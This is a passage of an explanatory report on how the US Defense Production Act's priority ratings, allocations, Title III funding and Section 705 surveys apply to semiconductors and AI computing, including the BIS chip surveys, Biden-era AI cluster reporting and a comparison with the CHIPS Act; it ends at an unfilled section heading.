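# The Defense Production Act and the supply of semiconductors and AI computing power

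## What does the Defense Production Act let the government do?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the president powers over private industry in the interest of national defense. Congress passed it less than three months after the Korean War began and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), the original law included powers to requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labor disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

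Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first and direct where scarce goods go. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and several separate powers, including Section 705, which lets the government compel companies to supply information. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how presidents have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries. How much they could do with it for chips and AI computing power depends on the wording of the law and on where the hardware comes from.

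### From chip design to data center

The supply chain starts with engineers at a company such as Nvidia, who design the circuits of an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the leading designers are American, but few of them own a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan, and a smaller share of its production is in Arizona.

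An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Advanced packaging, also done mainly in Taiwan, then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build these units into servers at factories in Asia, Mexico and increasingly the United States. The servers go into data centers, which also need cooling, networking, transformers, switchgear and backup generators. Much of the heavy electrical equipment in American data centers comes from abroad.

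The U.S. Code's *Territorial application of chapter* limits the Act to the United States, its territories and possessions, and the District of Columbia. Officials can therefore use it on a plant in Arizona, but not to make a plant in Taiwan or South Korea accept an order.

### Title I: priority ratings

Section 101 of the Act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) authorizes the president to require companies to accept and perform certain orders ahead of all others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The president may use either power as he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The main rules for using these powers are in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation*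 (2024) makes clear that DPAS can cover contracts between two private parties as well as government contracts.

A priority rating is a mark on an order. The Code of Federal Regulations sets two levels, DO and DX. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, which take precedence over unrated work. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that takes precedence over all of them. A program code follows the letters, so an order for a military aircraft is marked DO-A1 or DX-A1. The order must also give a definite delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), bear an authorized signature and state that it is a rated order for national defense use.

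A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it, and may not charge more or set different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has to rearrange its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires. Suppose a factory holds a DO order due on June 3 and receives a DX order due on July 15. It must put the DX order first only if it can't meet both dates. When orders of equal rank conflict, the company gives priority to the one due first or, if they are due on the same day, the one it received first.

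The grounds for refusal are narrow. A company may turn down a rated order if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, unless it is the US government, makes the item itself;
- filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related statutes.

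A company that cannot meet the requested date must reject it and offer the earliest date it can meet. It can refuse a date because of conflicts with rated orders of the same or higher rank, but not because of conflicts with unrated or lower-rated work. The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, the government can shorten these deadlines to as little as six hours.

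A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it orders the items it needs to fill that order. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings*, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put DO-A3 on its own order for the semiconductors inside. The chip supplier must do the same with its suppliers, and so on down the supply chain. Buyers may not use a rating to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. They also need specific approval from Commerce or another authorized agency to use a rating to buy production equipment, or to buy items for expanding a plant outside a rated construction project. So a rated order for chips does not by itself give a foundry priority in buying new chipmaking machines.

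Willful violation is a crime, though the fines are small for a large company. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology, lists the maximum penalty under the Act as a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The maximum is $50,000 and three years under the Selective Service Act and related statutes, which separately let the government prioritize military orders. An injunction is probably the bigger threat, since a court could make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

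A commercial customer whose order is delayed has little recourse. Section 707 shields companies from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. In *Defense Production Act Lapse*, the law firm Haynes Boone interprets this as protecting them from breach-of-contract claims. Most activity under Title I is routine purchasing. The firm cites a Government Accountability Office count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024.

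### Allocations and the scarcity finding

A priority rating changes which orders a supplier fills first. An allocation lets the government decide who gets a scarce material, service or facility, or how they may use it.

Section 101(b) restricts the most intrusive uses of these powers. The president may not use them "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

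The statute requires a scarcity finding only when the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition on Title I as a whole. A rated order for a radar set does not need a finding. On the statute's plain wording, neither does an allocation that serves a particular defense program and leaves general civilian distribution alone. A plan to decide which civilian buyers across the country get a product does need one. The rule covers chips because the Act's definition of "materials" includes components and finished products.

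In a recent example, President Trump found on July 30, 2026, that certain recoverable critical minerals were scarce and essential to national defense. A week later, BIS published an allocation order for tungsten scrap and "black mass," the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. Since August 27, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, US sellers have had to direct all of their monthly sales to US persons unless BIS grants an adjustment or exception. The order lasts a year, and BIS may extend it (Holland & Knight, 2026). It works much like an export ban but is legally separate from export controls. A seller with DPAS authorization still needs an export license wherever the export rules require one, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

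A separate provision, Section 101(c), lets the president prioritize or allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. The president must first find that they are scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy or to building energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without using this authority. Transformers and turbines fit these criteria much better than chips do.

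The president can also designate a material as scarce, which makes hoarding it illegal under the U.S. Code section *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. The president cannot use the Act to set wages or prices unless Congress first authorizes it by joint resolution.

### Title III and Section 705

Title III lets the government guarantee private loans, lend directly, buy products, commit to buying future output, pay subsidies, and install equipment in private factories. The recipients must be "domestic sources," a term that covers American and Canadian businesses and sometimes British and Australian ones. Congress has to appropriate the funds in advance.

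For purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under Section 303, the president must normally determine personally that the product is essential to national defense, that American industry will not supply it in reasonable time without help, and that the support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. For loans and guarantees, an agency head can make the required determination, which includes finding that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms. Section 303 support above $50 million for a single shortfall also requires an act of Congress.

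These safeguards are limited because the president can waive the main Section 303 requirements during a national emergency, or when he judges that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents do so "with some regularity," citing waivers by Biden in February 2023 and Trump in April 2026.

Section 705 lets the government require companies to provide information, including for studies of the industrial base. BIS used this authority for its survey of older-generation chips, which began in January 2024.

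### What counts as national defense, and who holds the powers

Nearly everything above depends on the meaning of "national defense," which Congress has defined broadly. The term covers military programs, energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, military and critical infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity." Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The definition does not name chips or AI, but they are covered through the programs they serve, and such a program would not be hard to find.

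Presidents have used the broad discretion the Act gives them. In October 2026, CBS News reported that President Trump planned to spend DPA money on refining more gasoline and diesel (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." The statutory text does little to prevent such use.

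Presidents delegate most of these powers, chiefly through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. The Commerce Department holds the Title I powers over industrial resources, which include chips and servers, and authorizes other agencies to rate orders for approved programs. Agriculture holds the powers over food, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transportation, and Defense over water. The Department of Energy received the powers over energy, but that is changing. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, 2026, gives Interior its own procedures for rated orders and allocations in energy, citing changes in delegations. A data center's processors and its power supply may therefore fall under different departments.

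### Expiry, and what a lapse does

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The last long renewal ended on September 30, 2025, and most of the powers lapsed. In November, Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, and in December it extended them to September 30, 2026.

The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill, which moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (section 2004, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House approved the bill by 370 votes to 48 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and the president signed it on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). As of December 5, no later extension appeared to have become law.

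If the Act's termination date passes, the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* keeps four sections in force: the ban on wage and price controls, the Section 707 liability shield, the provision for voluntary agreements among companies, and the review of foreign investments. A separate 1975 law preserves the energy power in Section 101(c) in its 1975 form.

A lapse does not affect the carrying out of earlier contracts and commitments, so existing rated orders stay binding. During the 2025 lapse, Haynes Boone concluded that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, though they could arguably place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating. The armed forces may have another legal basis for priority orders. In January 1991, during an earlier lapse, the president delegated priority powers under the Selective Service Act and related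 statutes. That order, which the U.S. Code reprints, treats the DPA's priority rules as implementing those statutes too. It could support some military orders but would be a poor basis for civilian ones.

It is less clear whether Section 705 survives. It is not among the four permanent sections, but its text, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, entitles the president to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." The natural reading is that this power continues for two years after the Act expires, because those words would otherwise have no effect. A company could still cite the expiry clause to resist a new survey.

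### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

On April 15, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to report H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, to the full House. The bill would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. As of August 13, it had no companion in the Senate.

Its biggest change is to Title I. The president could use the priority power only to address a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the power. As written, it would, because agencies now place many rated orders that aren't tied to an emergency. But much would depend on how closely an order had to match the emergency, since presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in effect at once, some of them decades old.

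The bill would loosen some funding limits and tighten others. The fund that pays for Title III could keep up to $2 billion from one year to the next, instead of $750 million, and large Section 303 projects would no longer need an act of Congress. But the president would lose the emergency waiver, and a member of the interagency Defense Production Act Committee would make the determination that the president must now make personally.

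H.R. 7688 would also limit the government's power to buy shares in companies. The Act does not explicitly mention equity, but the Defense Department used Section 303 in 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The bill would bar any purchase that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company, and would allow smaller stakes only if the company could not raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms. The government would have to sell those stakes as soon as commercially feasible.

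## What have compulsory surveys shown about chips and computing clusters?

BIS has surveyed American industries, from shipbuilding to rocket propulsion, since 1986. By January 2024, it had carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys (BIS, 2024). Section 705 makes the answers compulsory, which matters for chips because companies guard information about their suppliers, prices and inventories.

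### How a Section 705 survey works

A survey usually starts with a request from another agency that wants to know whether an industry can meet defense needs. BIS must first define the survey's scope and purpose and confirm that no existing authoritative source has adequate data. The Office of Management and Budget also reviews the survey.

BIS can then question anyone likely to have relevant information, including companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. It said in its 2015 survey rule that even a raw-material supplier several transactions away from the finished product might have to answer. BIS has less reach abroad, and it can exempt an organization with no physical presence in the United States.

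The regulations in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* require recipients to send a complete answer by the deadline. A company that gives totals where BIS asked for details has not complied, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse it from answering. BIS may exempt a company that has no connection to the subject, is less than a year old or closed more than a year ago. It may also exempt a company when answering would be impractical. Extensions are generally for two weeks at most, and asking for one does not pause the deadline.

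If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Defying the court's order is contempt. As with rated orders, willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Federal law allows disclosure only if the government finds that secrecy would harm the national defense, and an official who willfully leaks an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to give one. BIS publishes results only in aggregate, so outsiders cannot check its calculations against the companies' answers.

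### The voluntary request of 2021

In September 2021, during a chip shortage that had idled car factories, the Commerce Department first tried a voluntary survey, giving chip makers and buyers 45 days to fill out questionnaires about inventories and sales. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that suppliers suspected customers of stockpiling, while customers complained that suppliers would not explain cuts to their orders. She warned companies that she might use the Defense Production Act if they didn't answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House weighs invoking defense law over chip shortage* (2021).

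Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted the request, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Raimondo then called the heads of the major chip producers herself. On the day of the deadline, she said they had all promised to comply and that she would not need the Act (Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*).

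The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. It reported in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* that median inventory of the chips buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. At that level, a two- or three-week shutdown at a chip plant overseas could stop an American factory. The figure covers only the products buyers chose to highlight, not all chips. Respondents said the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. Many of the scarcest chips were made with older processes.

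The request was legally voluntary, but companies answered it under an explicit threat, so it is weak evidence that the government can get such data without compulsory powers. Even with the threat, Commerce had to follow up with companies that had not replied or had given little detail.

### The industrial-base report of December 2023

Congress had already ordered a broader study in Section 9904 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, which required the Commerce Department to assess the microelectronics industry using a survey under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the survey to about 200 organizations in October 2022 and finished collecting data in May 2023. BIS's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) estimates that the 194 organizations that responded accounted for 63 percent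 of global chip sales.

BIS combined the answers with public data and estimated that 47 percent of the industry's research and development and 27 percent of its design took place in the United States, but only 12 percent of chip fabrication and less than 2 percent of assembly, testing and packaging. Companies based in the United States had nearly half of their chips packaged in Taiwan or China.

Respondents most often named foreign competition as their greatest challenge, and many pointed to low-cost Chinese production. BIS estimated that China had given its chip industry $150 billion in subsidies over the previous decade. It warned that Chinese overcapacity could make older types of chips unprofitable to produce in the United States and allied countries.

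The survey covered companies that design, make or sell chips. It could not show how many Chinese-made chips ended up in American cars, medical devices and weapons, because it did not cover the companies that build those products. When the Commerce Department released the report in December 2023, it announced a second survey to find out.

### The legacy chip survey

BIS launched the second survey on January 18, 2024. It covered legacy chips, which are made with older processes, usually at 28 nanometers or larger. These chips control engines, manage power and read sensors. They made up 88 percent of chips sold worldwide in 2023 and 40 percent of sales by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025).

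In a phone call with Raimondo that month, before the questionnaires went out, Chinese Commerce Minister Wang Wentao expressed serious concern about the survey. Raimondo replied that national security was not negotiable and that American policy did not aim to contain China's economic development, Asia Times reported.

BIS published the results on December 6, 2024. According to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 97 companies that put chips into their products answered. They had nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue and used about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of global chip sales in 2023. They came from six industries:

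- aerospace and defense
- automotive
- consumer products
- industrial products
- medical and healthcare
- technology hardware, software and services

BIS asked them which chips their products contained, where those chips came from and how sure they were. It also asked whether the products went into government or defense supply chains. A separate group of 22 chip suppliers answered questions about their use of Chinese foundries.

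The main results count only chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China. They leave out chips made in China by foreign companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments.

| What BIS measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies reporting some Chinese-made chips in their products | 38% |
| Companies able to say their products had none | 17% |
| Companies unable to tell | 44% |
| Products that contained or likely contained at least one, by revenue | 66% |
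| Products that companies were highly confident had none, by revenue | 10% |
| Chinese-made share of all chips in the products, by number | 2.8% |
| Chinese-made share of all chips in the products, by value | 1.3% |

Chinese-made chips can appear in 66 percent of products while making up only 2.8 percent of chips because modern products contain so many chips. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700. If 2.8 percent of chips were Chinese-made and manufacturers distributed them at random, a product with 25 chips would have about an even chance of containing at least one. With 100 chips, the chance would be about 94 percent. Including chips from foreign-owned factories in China raises the share of products with at least one from 66 to 84 percent.

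BIS (2024) overstated the results in its press release. It announced that "more than 2/3" of products contained Chinese chips, but the report's figure was 66 percent and included products that only "likely" contained them. The report gives better support to the complaint by Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, that companies were "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. Respondents had full or fairly high confidence in their knowledge of the chips in just under a third of their products.

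Much of this ignorance comes from how companies buy chips. A manufacturer often gets them through distributors or inside finished components, and the supplier may refuse to provide a parts list. Even if someone takes the product apart, the markings on a chip may identify only its designer and not the foundry. Nearly all of the Chinese-made chips in the survey came from American or European designers, so buying from a Western brand does not avoid them.

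Defense suppliers also often didn't know which foundries made their chips. Most products with known defense uses probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry, but respondents could name the foundry for only 23 percent of those products. This will make it harder to comply with Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023, which, starting in December 2027, bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies.

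The chip suppliers used Chinese foundries mainly to save money. Where they could compare prices, 72 percent of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry, and the median price was 10 percent lower. But they said no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips they ordered from Chinese foundries. That is more worrying than the 2.8 percent figure, since one missing part can stop an assembly line, however small its share of the total.

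The estimates of overall use are uncertain. Three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the estimated Chinese-made chips, so a mistake by one of them could change the total a lot. Respondents knew nothing about the chips in 10 percent of products by value. BIS argued that these products were unlikely to change the overall picture much. That may be right, because companies with good and poor knowledge of their chips gave similar estimates, but companies that don't know where their chips come from can't confirm it. BIS called the sample representative of US industry, yet it picked industries that use many legacy chips and published no margins of error. The results are best treated as a rough picture of 97 large buyers in 2024. They can't show whether any chip had been tampered with, or how quickly buyers could replace Chinese suppliers in a crisis.

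### Did the survey lead to tariffs?

On December 23, 2024, 17 days after BIS published its report, the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of China's legacy chip industry under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other penalties in response to unfair foreign trade practices. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* that the BIS report was a factor in the decision.

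The official documents do not confirm this. USTR did not cite the survey in *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation; Hearing; and Request for Public Comments* (2024), and the White House did not mention it in *President Biden Takes Action to Protect American Workers and Businesses* (2024). USTR relied instead on evidence about China's factories, including a projection that China would have about half of the world's capacity for older logic chips by 2029. The survey measured the chips already in American companies' products.

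A year later, USTR concluded that China's practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) imposed a new tariff on Chinese chips, initially set at zero. The rate will rise on June 23, 2027, and USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier. The new tariff is in addition to a 50 percent tariff from an older Section 301 case. USTR again did not cite the survey, but it had not yet released its full report on the investigation (EY, 2025). The Chinese embassy said it opposed any tariffs (Zawya, *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027*).

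The tariff also does not cover much of what BIS found. It applies to chips, wafers and related materials imported as separate goods, but many Chinese chips enter the country inside cars, appliances and other finished products. Officials had reportedly discussed a "component tariff" on those chips, but importers would have to know where the chips came from, and the survey showed that many don't. The survey may well have helped make the case for an investigation, but no public evidence shows that it determined the tariff's rate, timing or coverage.

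Other chip tariffs have separate origins. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain semiconductors under Section 232, a national security trade law (JD Supra, *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*). In November 2026, USTR proposed tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. China would face the highest rates, and the duties could start in January (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

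### Reporting AI models and clusters

President Biden tried to use the same law to get information about AI. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups. Developers of the most powerful AI models would have to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power.

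Until Commerce set its own definitions, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI accelerator at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, without the extra speed it can gain by skipping zeros. A cluster would therefore need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

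The order did not specify a precision, which matters because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a cluster of about 50,000 could reach the same threshold. Few clusters had close to 100,000 accelerators in 2023, but Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that his company xAI had brought a cluster of that size online in Memphis.

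That same month, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Companies would notify BIS each quarter if they had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had run a pilot survey earlier in the year but published no results comparable to those on legacy chips.

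President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Three days later, he told agencies to review the actions they had taken under the order. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to evaluate powerful models in partnership with their developers, but did not revive the reporting requirement. California adopted part of the idea that September in SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not create a register of computing clusters.

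### Does Section 705 allow routine reporting?

Critics of Biden's order, including Republican politicians and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise a new technology. The Act's text partly supports them. It lets the government demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers "industry studies" of the industrial base. That phrase suggests a study with an end date more than a permanent monitoring system. Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

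BIS based its proposal on the industry-studies authority. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers increasingly depend on advanced AI, so the government needs to know whether American companies can provide reliable and secure models. The wording of Section 705 also supports BIS. It lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by regulation, lets him decide what is necessary, and does not limit the government to a single request.

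No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. The cluster requirement was probably easier to defend, because BIS already asks chip companies where their facilities are and how much they can produce, and a data center's location and computing power are similar information. Safety-test results are further from an ordinary study of industrial capacity, and requiring companies to submit them every quarter looks more like regulation of AI.

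The revocation of Biden's order did not change Section 705 or the general survey rules. In 2025, BIS sought to extend its clearance for mandatory surveys, estimating that 28,000 respondents would spend 8 to 14 hours each. BIS could therefore send the owners of large clusters a one-time survey without reviving the order, as long as the Act is in force. It would have a stronger legal case for this than it had for quarterly reports.

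## What has the Act paid for, and how does that compare with the CHIPS Act?

After President Biden signed a determination on March 27, 2023, the government used Title III to pay companies to do more circuit board and packaging work in the United States. It was already making these payments when BIS reported in December 2023 that less than 2 percent of chip assembly, testing and packaging took place in the country.

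### From determination to award

The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2023-06* (2023) contains the three findings about printed circuit boards and advanced packaging that Section 303 normally requires. Biden had made the same findings about radiation-hardened chips in December 2021. Satellites and nuclear missiles need these chips, which keep working in conditions that would disable ordinary ones.

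In both documents, Biden then waived paragraphs 1 to 6 of Section 303(a), on the ground that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. Waiving paragraph 6 mattered more than waiving paragraph 5, which requires the three findings he had just made. Paragraph 6 requires the president to notify Congress of a shortfall before acting, and limits support to $50 million without an act of Congress. Paragraph 1 sets out the purposes and forms of support, and paragraphs 2 to 4 mostly concern farm products and terms of resale.

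Biden had also lifted the $50 million limit for several defense supply chains, including electronics, in February 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Production Act Title III*. The department made its first circuit board award less than eight months after the March determination, giving $39.9 million to Calumet Electronics in Michigan. Calumet makes substrates, the small, dense boards that connect a chip to the larger circuit board beneath it. A month later, GreenSource Fabrication received $46.2 million for similar work. TTM Technologies received $30 million for manufacturing equipment and prototype designs, according to EMSNow's *Department of Defense Awards $30 Million to Expand Domestic Printed Circuit Board*.

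These awards add up to $116.1 million. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, reported in *Defense Production Act Purchases* (2026) that it committed $116.6 million to three circuit board and packaging projects in fiscal 2024. These are almost certainly the same three. The total is more than twice the $50 million limit, so without a waiver the Pentagon would probably have had to go back to Congress.

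The Pentagon also used Title III for other microelectronics. Honeywell received two awards for radiation-hardened chips (Shephard, *Honeywell gains contract to sustain radiation-hardened military microelectronics*, 2022; Maher, *DOD commits $26M to uphold radiation-hardened microelectronics supply chain*, 2024).

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | September 2022 | $25.9 million | Radiation-hardened chips |
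| Six Sigma | May 2023 | $10 million | Copper solder columns that attach chips to boards in military and aerospace equipment |
| Calumet Electronics | November 2023 | $39.9 million | Substrates and circuit board cores |
| GreenSource Fabrication | December 2023 | $46.2 million | Substrates, dense circuit boards and advanced packaging |
| Ensign-Bickford Aerospace & Defense | March 2024 | $11.7 million | Circuit board assemblies for hypersonic weapons |
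| TTM Technologies | Fiscal 2024 | $30 million | Dense circuit boards and substrates |
| Honeywell | September 2024 | $25.8 million | Radiation-hardened chips, including work on a 90-nanometer process |

The clearest result so far is TTM's new factory in DeWitt, New York. Senator Chuck Schumer's office announced the opening in *Schumer, After Delivering $30 Million in Fed Funding* and said the factory would add 400 jobs. Schumer credited the federal money with getting the project started. His claim is hard to check, because TTM had planned to invest up to $130 million in the plant, according to the New York State Senate, and some of the award paid for work at the company's other sites.

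The Department of War reports how much it has spent on radiation-hardened chips but not how many it has received. It committed $137.6 million between fiscal 2019 and 2025, so some of the work began before Biden's determination, and it planned to spend another $40.1 million in fiscal 2026. Honeywell's first contract in the table was due to end in September 2024, the same month the Pentagon announced the second. This looks more like continuing support for a supplier with few other customers than a one-time expansion.

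### Did any of the money reach AI hardware?

AI servers also need advanced packaging and circuit boards. In a typical AI accelerator, the processor and memory sit on a thin layer with wiring fine enough to carry data between them. This assembly sits on a substrate, which connects the assembly's tiny contacts to ones large enough for a circuit board. The board delivers power and links the accelerator to the rest of the server. A shortage of any of these parts can delay servers even when the foundry has finished the processors. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC's packaging capacity was one of the main limits on Nvidia's output.

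The Title III awards went to companies that make related products, but for military customers. The Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $39.9 Million to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chains* (2023) lists radar, electronic warfare, processing and communications as uses for Calumet's substrates. GreenSource's new facility would offer "high-mix, low-volume" production, according to Defense and Munitions' *GreenSource Fabrication LLC*. That means making many designs in small batches, which suits weapons programs, whereas AI server makers want large numbers of the same part. TTM also sells circuit boards to data center customers, but when its DeWitt plant opened, the head of the company's defense business described the plant as being for defense programs.

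None of the announcements mentions AI accelerators, high-bandwidth memory or AI servers. The awards may still help the AI industry indirectly by giving American engineers experience with substrates that companies now buy mostly from Asia. In September 2024, Joel Dodge, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, proposed a more direct approach, in which the government would use the Act to buy semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud computing service, according to the university's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*.

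### The CHIPS Act is much larger

Congress considered using Title III for chips when it created the CHIPS program in January 2021. Section 4658 of the United States Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* (2021) gave the president 180 days to send Congress a plan for any use of Title III to expand domestic microelectronics production. The section did not require any spending, and any support would need an appropriation and a finding that domestic industry fell short. Congress put most of the money into the CHIPS program instead.

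The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. By comparison, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $10 billion of that was for the pandemic.

An advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion. The $50 million limit in Section 303 is 0.25 percent of that, and every Title III award in the table is below that limit. A CHIPS grant can reach $3 billion for a single project, or more if the president certifies that national security requires it. Chip makers can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised in July 2025 from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying investment for plants that begin construction by the end of 2026. If all the spending on a $20 billion plant qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion.

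The two laws also have different purposes. CHIPS grants are meant to increase American chip production for economic and security reasons. They can pay for fabrication, assembly, testing, packaging and research facilities in the United States, and foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung can receive them. Title III can support almost any product the president finds essential to national defense, from missile parts to chemicals. It is therefore useful for ordinary circuit boards, which CHIPS manufacturing grants do not cover.

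CHIPS recipients have to meet more conditions. To qualify, a company must:

- have an offer of support from a state or local government;
- commit to investing in workers and the local community;
- arrange training with local schools or colleges;
- have a plan to keep the plant running without further federal aid for it.

The Commerce Department sets start and completion dates for major projects and can recover some or all of the money if a company misses them. The department must recover the full amount if the company knowingly shares sensitive technology, through joint research or licensing, with certain foreign entities, including companies the Chinese government controls.

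In 2022, Congress added a limit on expansion in China. For ten years after an award, a CHIPS recipient generally may not take part in a significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing there, with exceptions for some legacy chip plants. The Defense Production Act contains no similar rule, though officials can write one into an individual Title III agreement. Export controls may still stop a company from sending advanced equipment to China.

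CHIPS money has also reached the AI supply chain. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded more than $30 billion, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. SK Hynix was due to receive up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, and Amkor up to $407 million for an advanced packaging plant in Arizona.

Even the Pentagon's largest effort to secure advanced chips, a program called Secure Enclave, relies on CHIPS Act money. It aims to give the military a domestic source of advanced chips, from design to finished product. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that the Pentagon runs the program with the Commerce Department and that Intel received the first order. The program's $3 billion budget is about 12 times what the Pentagon has reported committing under Title III to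 radiation-hardened chips, circuit boards and packaging combined.

### From grants to shares

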